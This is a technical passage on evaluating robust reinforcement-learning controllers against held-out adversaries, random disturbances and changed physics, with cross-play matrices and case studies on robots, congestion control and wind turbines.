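A fixed limit can also be too harsh in one place and too mild in another. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from severe disturbances, but on the bridge the same disturbances make crossing virtually impossible, however long the robot trains. They therefore compare the best possible return from each point without an adversary and under the harshest one, and permit only disturbances that leave at least a fraction α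 of the gap achievable. If those returns are 3,000 and 200 (invented numbers), then α = 0.5 permits only disturbances under which an adapted controller could still earn at least 200 + 0.5 × 2,800 = 1,600. They designed this limit for training. In a test, it would weaken the disturbances on the bridge, although a real gust would not weaken there.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) proposes setting the budget to the largest value that does not noticeably reduce the return on the undisturbed task. This too is a rule for training, and on HalfCheetah and Humanoid it led to a budget so small that the result resembled ordinary training. A test budget should come from the machine's expected surroundings, such as the error range of its sensors or the strongest gust on site. If these are uncertain, the evaluator can test several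 budgets, as the benchmark library *RoAd-RL* (2026) does, and report the return at each.

### Degrees of being held out

Two adversaries can both be new to a controller but differ greatly in how closely they resemble the ones it trained with. The table lists degrees of novelty from weakest to strongest.

| What the controller faces | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| An earlier checkpoint of its own training partner | It has not forgotten how to handle that adversary |
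| An adversary from a run with another seed | It does not depend on the habits of its own partner |
| An adversary from another training algorithm | It copes with disturbances that the first algorithm may rarely find |
| Another budget or channel | Some of its robustness extends beyond the limits it trained under |
| Another simulator, or real hardware | Its robustness does not rest on one simulator's errors, at least in the conditions tried |

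The earlier checkpoint was used in training, so it is not strictly held out. It belongs in the table because evaluators often have nothing else to test against.

The degrees are ordered by distance from training, not by harshness. An adversary from another seed may do far more damage than a change of channel. The degrees also differ in what can be inferred from them about the worst-case return. An adversary with a larger budget than ε may do things that ε forbids, so its score gives an upper bound on the worst-case return at the larger budget but not on W(π, ε), and it can't be used to calculate the overstatement at ε.

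According to Stanton and colleagues, evaluations typically used the same form of disturbance as training, which places them no higher than the third row. Lee and Lee went further and removed all learned adversaries at test time. Their training adversary could push the single pendulum with a force of up to 2.5 and the double pendulum with up to 5, while the tests included constant forces of 4 and 6. A force of 4 was therefore outside the training range for the single pendulum but inside it for the double pendulum.

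Hardware is the strongest held-out test but usually allows the fewest trials. If a robot takes twenty independent pushes without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Training, validation and test adversaries

In supervised learning, a programmer fits a model to a training set, chooses its settings on a validation set and measures the result once on a test set. Vinitsky and colleagues adapted this split because a high training return might not mean the settings were good: "it is possible that the agent was simply playing against a weak adversary".

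Adversaries can be divided into training, validation and test sets, just as simulators with changed physics have been. The engineer trains the controller against the training adversaries and uses the validation adversaries to choose the learning rate, the network size and the checkpoint to keep. The engineer then freezes the controller and runs it against the test adversaries once. Andam and colleagues found that attack settings that work against one controller often fail against another, so the test set should contain several kinds of adversary.

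The split fails if information about the test set reaches the controller by another route, most often through tuning. An engineer who tries five learning rates and keeps the one with the best test score has turned the test set into a validation set. Reporting the best of several controllers, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* does, has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training 21 controllers with each method, attacking all of them and reporting the one with median robustness.

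Stopping training when the test score peaks is an easily overlooked form of tuning. Wu and colleagues measured robustness to changed physics every five rounds during training, and anyone who chose a checkpoint by these scores could no longer use them as a test. Their final adversarial test was less open to this problem because they trained a separate adversary only after the controller was finished. Lee and Lee avoided the problem by always testing the last checkpoint.

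Adversaries can also be related without the evaluator noticing. Two adversaries saved under different names may behave similarly if they started from the same initial weights or if one is a further-trained copy of the other. Reusing a seed can even produce identical policies, as it did in the *GzDRL* experiment.

Validation scores are not a fair basis for choosing between methods if one of them was trained on the validation set. To get a strong baseline, Vinitsky and colleagues deliberately trained domain randomisation on the same ranges of mass and friction that they used for validation. On the Hopper, it beat training with three adversaries by 623 points on the validation set but by only 38 on the test set, although the test set was also harder for every method.

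The feasibility check can also leak test results into the choice of adversaries, because an evaluator who sees the controller fail against a test adversary may be inclined to declare that adversary unreasonable and drop it. The specialists have to settle whether the adversary is reasonable before anyone knows the controller's score.

### An invented allocation of 30 adversaries

Suppose that an evaluator has ten old training runs, none of which produced the controller under test, and that each run saved its adversary after rounds 300, 400 and 500. This gives 30 adversaries with the same budget. Runs 1 to 9 used one training algorithm with nine different seeds, and run 10 used another algorithm. The three adversaries from a run are likely to be near-copies, so the evaluator assigns whole runs to the sets:

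| Set | Runs | Adversaries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–5 | 15 | The controller practises against them |
| Validation | 6–7 | 6 | The engineer chooses settings and a checkpoint |
| Test | 8–10 | 9 | The evaluator scores the frozen controller once |

If the evaluator had split the 30 adversaries at random in the same proportions, on average seven of the nine test adversaries would have had a sibling, and so a near-copy, in the training set. The chance that neither of a test adversary's two siblings landed there would have been (14 × 13)/(29 × 28), or about 22 per cent.

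Suppose the controller scores 2,900 against near-copies of adversaries it practised with and an average of 1,700 against the rest. The random split would give a test score of about (7 × 2,900 + 2 × 1,700)/9 = 2,633, while the grouped split would give 1,700. The random split would therefore overstate the controller's performance against unfamiliar adversaries by more than 900 points.

The nine test scores come from only three runs, so they carry less information than nine independent scores. The evaluator should report an average for each run, say 1,900 for run 8, 1,700 for run 9 and 1,500 for run 10. Run 10 should be listed separately because it is the only one that tests the controller against an adversary trained with a different algorithm, and a single run is weak evidence of how the controller handles such adversaries. If the engineer then changes the controller in response to these scores,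 the adversaries from runs 8 to 10 become validation adversaries, and the next test needs new ones.

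## Testing with random disturbances and changed physics

The simplest held-out tests use no adversary. The evaluator freezes the controller, applies random pushes or changes the simulator's masses and friction, and measures the return. These tests take little compute and resemble many of the conditions a machine operates under in service. But they don't search for the controller's weaknesses, so they can miss the most harmful disturbance.

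### Running a sweep

A sweep is a series of tests in which one quantity changes in steps. A full set goes as follows:

1. Write down the distribution of the disturbances, including their size, direction, point of contact, duration and spacing.
2. Test at several sizes, starting from zero and going past the largest that the controller trained with.
3. Remove the pushes and run the controller on a grid of masses and frictions, again going beyond the training range.
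4. Repeat the tests for controllers from many training seeds, with the same random draws for every method under comparison.
5. Plot return against disturbance size, mark where the training range ends, and show the spread between seeds.

The first step, describing the training disturbances, requires more than stating a maximum force. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026) fully describes the random pushes it uses in training. Each push acts on the centre of an object in a random direction, with a force drawn uniformly between zero and a cap that rises to 20 newtons. It lasts 0.05 to 0.20 seconds and is followed by a pause of 0.75 to 2 seconds. In a test, this distribution would seldom produce a push that is both strong and long. If the durations are also uniform, only one push in 75 exceeds 18 newtons and lasts more than 0.18 seconds when the cap is at 20 newtons. Pushes also start at least 0.8 seconds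 apart, so the test would never include more frequent pushes, however many episodes the evaluator runs.

To test changed physics, Stanton and colleagues multiplied every friction value in the simulator by one number and plotted the return against that number for ten seeds. They then did the same for the masses. They summarised each curve as the area under it divided by the area under an ordinary controller's curve. They preferred the area to the lowest return because every controller gets the same minimum return at settings that make the task impossible.

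The area is an average, though, so high returns in one part of the range can hide a collapse in another. For example, a hypothetical controller A earns 3,000 over four fifths of the range and 200 over the rest, while controller B earns 2,400 throughout. A averages 2,440 and so has the larger area, but B is more robust. An evaluator can report the minimum return alongside the area after using the specialist check described earlier to remove impossible settings.

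### Three kinds of push on a one-line system

A system small enough to solve by hand shows how much a random test can miss. Let x be the distance of a cart from its target. At each step the controller applies a correction u, and a disturbance w pushes the cart by 1 to the left or right:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with u(t) = −k x(t).

The gain k sets the strength of the correction. With k = 1 the controller removes the whole error in one step, and with a larger k it overshoots. Substituting u gives x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) + w(t), so without pushes the error shrinks to zero only if k is between 0 and 2.

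Under a constant push of 1, the cart settles at x = 1/k, the solution of x = (1 − k)x + 1. If the pushes have random signs, each step multiplies the variance of x by (1 − k)² and adds 1, so the root mean square error settles at 1/√(1 − (1 − k)²). When k is above 1, the worst pushes alternate in sign, because the cart overshoots to the other side at every step and a push in that same direction carries it further. The error then approaches 1 + |1 − k| + |1 − k|² + … = 1/(1 − |1 − k|).

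| Gain k | Constant push | Random signs (root mean square) | Worst alternating push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 2.29 | 10.0 |

If the controller trains only against the constant push, a larger k always looks better because the error is 1/k. Training therefore drives k towards 2, the edge of instability. At k = 1.9, the error under the training push is about half its value at k = 1, but the error under the alternating push is ten times its value at k = 1. Random pushes reveal a problem and rank the three gains correctly, but the typical error they produce at k = 1.9 is less than a quarter of the worst-case error.

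Random pushes rarely form the harmful alternating pattern. Ten random signs in a row alternate with probability (1/2)⁹ = 1/512, because each sign after the first must differ from the one before. Those ten pushes move the k = 1.9 system from rest to 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ = 6.5. A run of 1,000 steps contains about two such stretches on average, so long runs help to find short patterns, but they help much less with long ones. Moving the system from rest to 9 takes at least 22 pushes, and 22 random signs alternate about once in two million attempts. An adversary that observes the cart can produce the pattern deliberately by pushing in the same direction as the controller's correction.

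### The 300-trial rule

A controller that fails in 1 per cent of trials has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, of getting through 300 independent trials without failing. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. With no failures in n trials, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

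The limit holds only for the distribution that produced the trials. Suppose each trial on the k = 1.9 system consists of ten random pushes from rest, and counts as a failure if the cart ends more than 6 from its target. Only the two alternating sequences cause a failure, so the true failure rate is 1/512, or 0.2 per cent. An evaluator who runs 300 trials has a 56 per cent chance of seeing no failures. They would then correctly conclude that the failure rate under random pushes is below 1 per cent, but the controller would still fail every time the pushes alternated.

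The trials also have to be independent. On the double pendulum, Lee and Lee ran 20 controllers from each training method for 50 episodes at each force. The controllers trained by their own method never fell at forces up to 2. If the 1,000 episodes at each of those forces were independent, they would put the fall rate below 0.3 per cent. But the force was constant and every starting value lay within 0.01 of zero, so each controller's 50 episodes were nearly identical. It is safer to count each training run as one trial. Twenty trials without a fall put the rate only below about 14 per cent, the same limit as for the twenty pushes in the earlier hardware example.

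### Changed mass and friction on the Hopper

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL with changed masses and frictions in 2017. In 2020, Vinitsky and colleagues made such tests the main measure of robustness. Their validation set for the Hopper multiplied the mass of the torso and all friction values by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. Their test set had eight combinations, which multiplied friction by 1.3 for some body parts or the floor and by 0.7 for the rest. They trained ten seeds with each method and ran 20 episodes per setting, with no adversary present. The percentages in the table are changes from plain training.

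| Training method | Validation return | Test return | Lowest of the eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,182 | 472 | 410 |
| One adversary | 1,094 (−7.4%) | 913 (+93.4%) | 490 |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 (+72.6%) | 1,598 (+238%) | 600 |
| Domain randomisation | 2,662 (+125%) | 1,636 (+246%) | 1,560 |

Training with a single adversary showed no benefit on the validation set, but nearly doubled the return on the test set compared with the plain controllers. The results differed mostly because the plain controllers lost 60 per cent of their return between the two sets, while the single-adversary controllers lost 17 per cent.

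The gain of 93.4 per cent is an average over eight very different tests. On five of them, controllers trained with one adversary earned between 1,140 and 1,200, compared with 410 to 430 for plain training. On the other three, they earned 490 to 500, compared with 550 to 560 for plain training. Those three differences are small relative to the spread of the results, so they indicate no gain rather than a clear loss.

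Domain randomisation and training with three adversaries produced almost the same average score on the test set. However, the domain-randomised controllers earned at least 1,560 on every test, while the three-adversary controllers dropped to about 600 on three of them. The domain-randomised controllers had an advantage because they trained on the validation ranges, which included both extreme friction factors, though never with both in the same simulation.

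### Domain randomisation on its own training range

The same experiment on HalfCheetah shows that training on a range of physics doesn't guarantee a good result even within that range. The mass factor ran from 0.5 to 1.5 and the friction factor from 0.1 to 0.9. On these ranges, the domain-randomised controllers averaged 3,864, while plain controllers, which had trained only on the unchanged simulator, averaged 5,659. On the test set, they scored 3,656 and 5,592 respectively. Training with five adversaries did best on both sets.

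Vinitsky and colleagues found that the randomised controllers did well on slippery floors and badly elsewhere. They suggest that this is because domain randomisation maximises average return, which lets a controller give up return in some settings to gain it in others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the plain controllers had a higher average over the same range. The learning algorithm therefore failed to find a policy as good as the plain controllers, even on the average it was maximising. Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame optimisation difficulties.

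Domain randomisation became the most robust method when the friction range was changed to 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value. The first range contained only factors below 1, so every training floor was more slippery than normal. Learning to run may be harder on such floors, but the experiment does not settle this. Either way, an evaluator should test a randomised controller on its training range and on the unchanged simulator before trying more extreme conditions.

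Work from 2026 supports domain randomisation with similar reservations. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that randomising over too wide a range can make a controller overcautious even on the normal robot, and recommends testing on held-out parameter settings and delays. *GzDRL* trained policies to balance a pendulum on a quadrotor, one group of them with masses, inertias and motor delays that varied by up to 10 per cent. That group had a lower return than the other during training (398 against 428) but a higher return over 1,000 episodes with randomised physics (643 against 440), so ranking the policies by training return would have picked the less robust group.

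How much randomisation helps also depends on the machine. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a pendulum controller backed by a safety system. At 0.7 times the normal mass, the safety system's activation rate was 30 per cent after ordinary training and zero after training with the mass randomised between 0.6 and 1.4 times normal. A quadrotor controller, which was already robust, gained almost nothing from randomisation. The pendulum result does not show whether the benefit extends to masses outside the training range, since 0.7 lies within it.

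Tests on hardware can reveal differences that don't appear in simulation. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that controllers trained without randomisation could not swing a real pendulum anywhere near upright.

### How stable and how wide a sweep should be

A sweep after training measures only one checkpoint. Wu and colleagues' UACER method (December 2025) aims to steady adversarial training by combining several estimates of the return. They swept parameters such as mass and friction every five rounds during 200 rounds of training, using four simulated tasks and five seeds, and removed the adversary for each sweep. Earlier, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* had applied such tests to trained controllers on 15 tasks.

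The repeated sweeps show that robustness can be gained and lost quickly during training. On Hopper-Hop, a hopping task, the average drop from one sweep to the next was 28 per cent for UACER and between 30 and 36 per cent for the five other methods. On Walker-Run, it was about 2 per cent for UACER and 3 to 5 per cent for the others. A score on Hopper-Hop therefore depends heavily on the round in which training stopped. An evaluator can measure this variation by sweeping several neighbouring checkpoints, without choosing among them.

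Lee and Lee's experiments (March 2026) show why a sweep should go past the training range. Their method, CoDRA, rewards the adversary for the cost it causes relative to the square of its force, which reduces the incentive to use larger forces. On the double pendulum, they trained with a force limit of 5 and tested constant forces of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6. At a force of 4, CoDRA's controllers fell in 8 per cent of episodes and those of the other methods in 54 to 100 per cent. At 6, CoDRA's fell in 78 per cent and the others in 87 to 100 per cent. A plot that ended at the training limit would not have shown that CoDRA lost most of its lead. CoDRA's cost at 6 was still lower than RARL's, 7.29 against 8.01, but the difference was only marginally significant over 20 seeds.

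On the pendulum, CoDRA's cost stayed below 0.7 in eight of the nine combinations of link masses tested, but reached 6.17 when the lower link had half its normal mass and the upper link had twice its normal mass. Another method's cost for that combination was 1.65. CoDRA's average cost over all nine was 0.89, so the average alone doesn't reveal this weakness.

To find out whether a learned adversary was needed, Lee and Lee also trained controllers against a random force redrawn at every step. On the double pendulum, this was the best alternative to CoDRA in most conditions, though at a force of 2 its cost was 2.54 against CoDRA's 0.62. On the single pendulum, the same kind of training gave the highest cost of all seven methods in the worst mass setting. The k = 1.9 controller looked best under a constant force, so a sweep of constant forces needs to be paired with a test in which the force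 changes direction.

### Random and adversarial conditions under the same limits

The cleanest way to measure what random tests miss is to give a random generator and an adversary the same disturbance budget. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues did this in *CCLab* (May 2026) for congestion controllers, programs that decide how fast a computer sends data to fill a network link without building up a queue. They compared two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, with four designed by people.

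The adversary varied the link's bandwidth over time, producing a sequence called a trace. It could set the bandwidth to any value from 1 to 96 megabits per second, but the average change per step over a short window could not exceed 48. Without the limit on change, the adversary made the bandwidth jump between the extremes, which would defeat any controller and teach the tester little.

Chen and colleagues first ran each controller on ten random traces within these limits. They then trained an adversary against each controller to reduce the share of available bandwidth that the controller used. A controller can use less bandwidth by being cautious, which also shortens the queue, so they penalised the adversary whenever the queueing delay fell below its level on the random traces. They then replayed the most damaging trace made against each controller on all six controllers. The table gives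 the percentage of available bandwidth each controller used.

| Controller | Random traces | Trace made against it | Harshest of the six traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (learned) | 95.6 | 85.5 | 83.5 |
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Cubic | 94.5 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| Vegas | 65.2 | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| Illinois | 98.7 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| LP | 85.6 | 75.4 | 56.0 |

Illinois ranks first and Canopy fourth on the random traces. When each controller is scored on its own harshest trace, Orca ranks first, Canopy second and Illinois third. For four of the six controllers, the harshest trace was made against a different controller, so an adversary trained against a particular controller can also miss that controller's worst case. The table makes the adversaries look somewhat more effective than they are, because its first column averages ten random traces while the others use traces picked for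 the damage they do. Using each controller's lowest score on the ten random traces would have been a fairer comparison.

LP's failure resembles that of the k = 1.9 system. LP is designed to give way to other traffic, so it cuts its sending rate sharply when packets start to take longer to arrive. The adversary repeatedly raised and lowered the bandwidth. Each drop left too few packets in the queue to trigger a cut, but the delay built up over several cycles until LP backed off. LP then recovered too slowly to use the next rise in bandwidth. Random traces are subject to the same limits but seldom sustain this pattern.

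Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they altered a measurement instead of the bandwidth. All the controllers in this test use the shortest time a packet has taken to reach its destination and return. Orca used 83.8 per cent of the bandwidth with random errors in this measurement, compared with 81.4 per cent without errors. When an adversary could change the measurement by up to 50 per cent, Orca used only 73.7 per cent. A test with only random errors would have made Orca seem hardly to depend on the measurement.

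They also retrained Orca with adversarial traces in a fifth of its training draws. Its bandwidth use on the trace made against the original Orca rose from 85.5 to 91.7 per cent. On random traces it fell slightly, from 95.6 to 94.7 per cent, although another of their tables gives 90.8 for the same training mix. The adversary had fitted its trace to the original Orca's behaviour, so the 91.7 per cent is only an upper bound on the retrained Orca's worst-case bandwidth use.

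## Testing against saved adversaries from other training runs

Chen and colleagues took the worst trace made against each congestion controller and replayed it on the other five. An evaluator can also save the adversaries themselves and run them against a new controller. A saved adversary is a harder test than a recorded trace because it reacts to what the new controller does, and it takes little compute to run once trained. The easiest way to get such adversaries is to rerun the controller's own training program with different seeds.

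### The cross-play matrix

The test goes as follows:

1. Train several controller-adversary pairs with identical settings and different seeds.
2. Freeze every policy when its run ends.
3. Run every controller against every adversary, with the same starting positions for every pairing, and average the controller's return.
4. Enter the averages in a table with one row per controller and one column per adversary, so that the diagonal holds the pairs that trained together.
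5. Compare the mean of the diagonal with the mean of the other cells.

Here is an invented matrix for three runs:

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 900 | 300 | 420 |
| Controller 2 | 350 | 880 | 310 |
| Controller 3 | 280 | 400 | 920 |

The diagonal cells have a mean return of 900, and the other six have a mean of 2,060/6, or about 343. Mean return is therefore (900 − 343)/900, or 62 per cent, lower when a controller is tested against an adversary from another run.

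The lowest number in each row is an upper bound on that controller's worst-case return, provided all the adversaries had the same disturbance budget. The minima are 300, 310 and 280, so the scores on the diagonal exceed the worst-case returns by at least 600, 570 and 640. From best to worst, the controllers rank 3, 1, 2 by score against their own partners and 2, 1, 3 by minimum, although differences of 10 or 20 points would take many episodes to confirm.

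Each column shows how strong one adversary is. Excluding the diagonal cell, where the controller trained against that adversary, the column means are 315, 350 and 365. All three adversaries can therefore do serious harm, and the high scores on the diagonal don't come from weak adversaries. If adversary 3 had learned nothing and every controller earned 900 against it, the average loss would drop from 62 to 42 per cent without any change in the controllers, so it makes sense to check for a column of high returns before interpreting the loss.

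The percentage loss depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the task added 1,000 to the reward for every episode, the means would be 1,900 and 1,343, and the same controllers would seem to lose only 29 per cent. With a diagonal mean of 10 and an off-diagonal mean of −50, the formula gives a loss of 600 per cent. With means of −100 and −150, it gives a loss of −50 per cent, which looks like an improvement. It is undefined when the diagonal mean is zero. The difference between the means has none of these problems.

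The number of episodes needed per cell depends on how much the returns vary. With a standard deviation of 300, for example, the standard error of the mean is 67 for 20 episodes and 30 for 100. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a way to find a suitable number by experiment, for a task whose returns fall into two clusters, as the Hopper's do when it either falls or stays up. The experimenters ran a selection of agents on 100 fixed seeds at every checkpoint. They then applied a paired t-test to increasingly large subsets of the seeds and found that 50 were enough to tell a typical improvement from chance on that task.

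More episodes can't replace more training runs. Ten controller-adversary pairs fill 90 off-diagonal cells, but one unusual policy affects nine of those cells because they involve only ten controllers and ten adversaries. Simulation takes little compute compared with training, so large matrices are still practical. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) compares training methods in LaserTag by playing all ten seeds of one method against all ten of another on 13 human-designed levels, which gives 1,300 combinations for each pair of methods.

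### Joint policy correlation

The percentage loss comes from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues called the effect joint policy correlation. They trained pairs of players in small grid worlds, repeated each run with different seeds, and played 100 episodes for every combination of a first player from one run and a second player from another. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. In gathering, the players collect apples, and in pathfind, both players get a point when both reach their destinations.

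They compared two ways of training. In independent learning, each player treats the other as part of its surroundings. In the other, each player has a policy that acts at random and ten levels of policy above it. The policy at each of these ten levels trains against a mixture of the other player's policies from the same and lower levels, and the algorithm adjusts the proportions of the mixture as results come in.

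| Game | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | Mixture: same run | Mixture: different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

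Independent learners lost a third of their return against opponents from other training runs on one laser-tag map, and more than two thirds on a larger map where each player saw less of the game. Training against a mixture of opponents removed most of the loss. Five levels of the ladder were almost as effective as ten. On the larger map, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 per cent with five and 15.0 per cent with ten.

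Gathering and pathfind showed almost no loss under either method. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the players in these tasks don't need to coordinate, so changing partners makes little difference. A small loss can therefore mean that the opponent has little effect on the task, and comparing returns with the adversary on and off can help check this.

Pathfind also shows why the returns should be reported alongside the percentage loss. Mixture training reduced the loss from 2.2 per cent to zero, but its players earned returns of about 91 with partners from other runs, compared with 106 for the independent learners.

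On the small2 map, the mixture of all ten levels lost 5.5 per cent, but its top-level policy alone lost 14.7 per cent. If engineers train a mixture and then install one policy from it, they have to test that policy by itself.

To measure a robot's robustness to an adversary, the formula should use the controller's matrix alone. Lanctot and colleagues filled each cell with the sum of both players' returns, which is always zero in a zero-sum game, but their appendix gives each player a separate matrix. The appendix also extends the method to games with negative rewards, but it still divides by the diagonal mean, so a mean of zero is still a problem.

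### The swap experiment of 2020

Vinitsky and colleagues used two such matrices in the swap experiment where they found that controllers had specialised to their own adversary. One matrix came from runs with a single adversary and the other from runs with three, with 20 episodes per cell. With a single adversary, returns were high on the diagonal and very low everywhere else, while the controllers trained with three adversaries generally did well throughout the matrix.

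The second matrix is a gentler test than the first because each cell averages the controller's returns against all three adversaries from a run. A controller with hypothetical returns of 900, 900 and 150 would appear as 650. An evaluator who wants a bound on the worst case should give each adversary its own column.

Vinitsky and colleagues also acknowledged that the adversaries from the runs with three may simply be weaker, which is plausible because each got only about a third of the training. They answered this doubt with their tests of changed mass and friction. The answer is strong for the Hopper, where controllers trained against three adversaries earned 75 per cent more on the test set than those trained against one. It is weak for Ant, a four-legged robot, where the test returns were 3,206 with one adversary, 3,272 with three and 3,203 with five.

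A more direct check would take the controllers trained against one adversary and test them on adversaries from the runs with three. If the controllers also collapse there, those adversaries are not weak. If they do well, the second matrix provides little evidence about robustness.

A population of three adversaries may also produce fewer than three kinds of disturbance. Each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it acted, and it earns no reward for differing from the others. Vinitsky and colleagues relied for variety on random initial weights, noisy updates, and the incentive to attack wherever the controller was poorly defended. If a robot could fail in only one way, they expected all the adversaries to learn the same attack.

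### Building a pool of saved adversaries

Adversaries trained by the same algorithm with different seeds all miss the weaknesses that the algorithm fails to find, so the pool should include adversaries from several algorithms. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 adversaries per controller using three algorithms: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with SA-RL and 432 with Robust SARSA. PA-AD and SA-RL train a policy that chooses the false sensor readings, while Robust SARSA trains a network to estimate the value of the controller's actions and uses that network to compute the false readings.

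The pool should also contain adversaries from different stages of training. *PECAN* (2023), a method for training policies that cooperate with people, builds its groups of practice partners from initial, middle and final checkpoints to cover several levels of skill. An early adversary checkpoint may use a crude disturbance that later checkpoints no longer use because the controller they trained against learned to resist it, but another controller may never have encountered that disturbance.

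Collecting many checkpoints brings in near-copies, which distort averages. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that two, or two hundred, tasks that look different may test the same skill. In the invented matrix, controller 1 averages 360 against the two adversaries from other runs. If the pool held ten near-copies of adversary 3 instead of one, the average would rise to (300 + 10 × 420)/11, or 409, without any new kind of test. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating method that copies cannot affect, even in many-player games that are not zero-sum. For one controller, the row minimum is simpler. It stays at 300 however many copies of adversary 3 the pool contains, except that the lowest of a larger number of noisy averages tends to be slightly lower.

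An evaluator can find near-copies by recording a few thousand states from varied episodes, feeding them to every adversary and comparing the disturbances they output. If two adversaries' disturbances differ on average by less than, say, 2 per cent of the budget, the evaluator can keep just one of them in the pool. Similar returns are poor evidence that two adversaries are near-copies, because they can knock a robot over equally often in different ways.

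*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing cooperative policies, compares candidate partners in a more elaborate way. It trains each candidate under a different random reward, trains a best response to it, and describes the candidate by how that best response behaves. Two partners thus count as different if they call for different play. The toolkit then selects test partners with a sampling method that rarely picks similar candidates together, and adds some checkpoints. Such selection can shrink a pool considerably. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) keeps 12 of 24 candidates in one game and 12 of 60 in another. Sampling for variety can discard the most harmful adversary, so an evaluator building a pool of adversaries should put the harshest in first and sample the rest.

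### Measuring an adversary's strength on a reference controller

The harm an adversary does to its own partner is a misleading measure of its strength, which makes the harshest adversaries hard to find. In the invented matrix, every adversary looks harmless on the diagonal, where it faces its own partner. Shinzaki, Koda and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Zero-Shot Adaptation for mmWave Beam-Tracking on Overhead Messenger Wires*, which studies a small radio station hanging from a wire between two telephone poles. Their controller keeps a narrow beam pointed at a receiver on a nearby building while the wire sways. The adversary can add a 10-metre-per-second wind from any of six directions at each step.

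They expected the controller to become robust to this adversary, so a high received power would not show whether the adversary had learned anything. They therefore trained a second controller without an adversary and kept it fixed as a proxy. After each training episode, they let the adversary disturb the proxy and recorded the received power. The power fluctuated but tended to fall over 400 episodes, which showed that the adversary was learning to reduce it.

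The final controller delivered more power on a slackened wire than two controllers trained differently. With the spring constant, the measure of tension, at a tenth of its training value, it delivered −13.2 decibel-milliwatts, compared with −14.5 for a controller trained without an adversary and −13.8 for one trained in random extra wind. The controller trained without an adversary was 1.3 decibels below the final controller, which is about 26 per cent less power.

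A single reference controller gives only a rough ranking of the adversaries. If that controller is very fragile, any push will topple it, and all the adversaries will seem equally strong. Two reference controllers, one with robust training and one without, separate the adversaries better. The evaluator should choose both before scoring the controller under test and use them for every adversary in the pool.

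### Three training schemes on a two-turbine wind farm

In April 2026, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues applied most of these ideas to one system in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They simulated two turbines in line with a west wind, seven rotor diameters apart. The front turbine slows the air behind it, so the rear one produces less power. A controller can turn the front turbine slightly out of the wind, which reduces that turbine's power but steers the slow air past the rear one. The reward is the farm's power divided by its power without steering, minus 1, so a reward of 0.08 means steering increased power by 8 per cent.

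The adversary falsifies the sensor readings. It can shift the measured wind speed by up to 4 metres per second, the wind direction by 10 degrees, the turbines' angles by 20 degrees and their power by 0.5 megawatts. These limits are large, since the real wind varied only between 6 and 7 metres per second in speed and within 6 degrees in direction. Each error can change by at most a tenth of its limit per control step, so it takes 100 seconds to reach full size. As in the sensor-error experiments described earlier, only the adversary observes the true state.

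Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training the two sides:

- In the arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trains against that controller.
- In synthetic self-play, each new controller trains against a "zoo" of all earlier adversaries together with ordinary random sensor errors, drawn with equal probability.
- In self-play, one controller and one adversary learn at the same time.

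Within each scheme, they ran every controller against every adversary in the same five wind episodes, each 2,000 seconds long. They added a row for an expert controller that plans with the wake model PyWake, and columns for perfect sensors and for random errors.

On the diagonal of the arms-race matrix, unlike in the invented example, the adversaries consistently beat their own controllers. As in the wind game, the order of training explains this. Controller 5 trained against adversary 4, and adversary 5 then trained against controller 5, so the adversary in each diagonal pair trained last. The cells that might make the controllers look better than they are lie next to the diagonal, where each controller faces the adversary it trained against. The adversary also came to dominate in the self-play scheme.

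The matrix also showed forgetting in both controllers and adversaries. Later arms-race controllers generally did worse with perfect sensors, and two of them could no longer operate under random errors or with perfect sensors. Adversaries from the arms race and from synthetic self-play drifted away from what had confused the PyWake expert and harmed it less than the first adversaries had. A pool of only final checkpoints would have left out those more harmful early adversaries.

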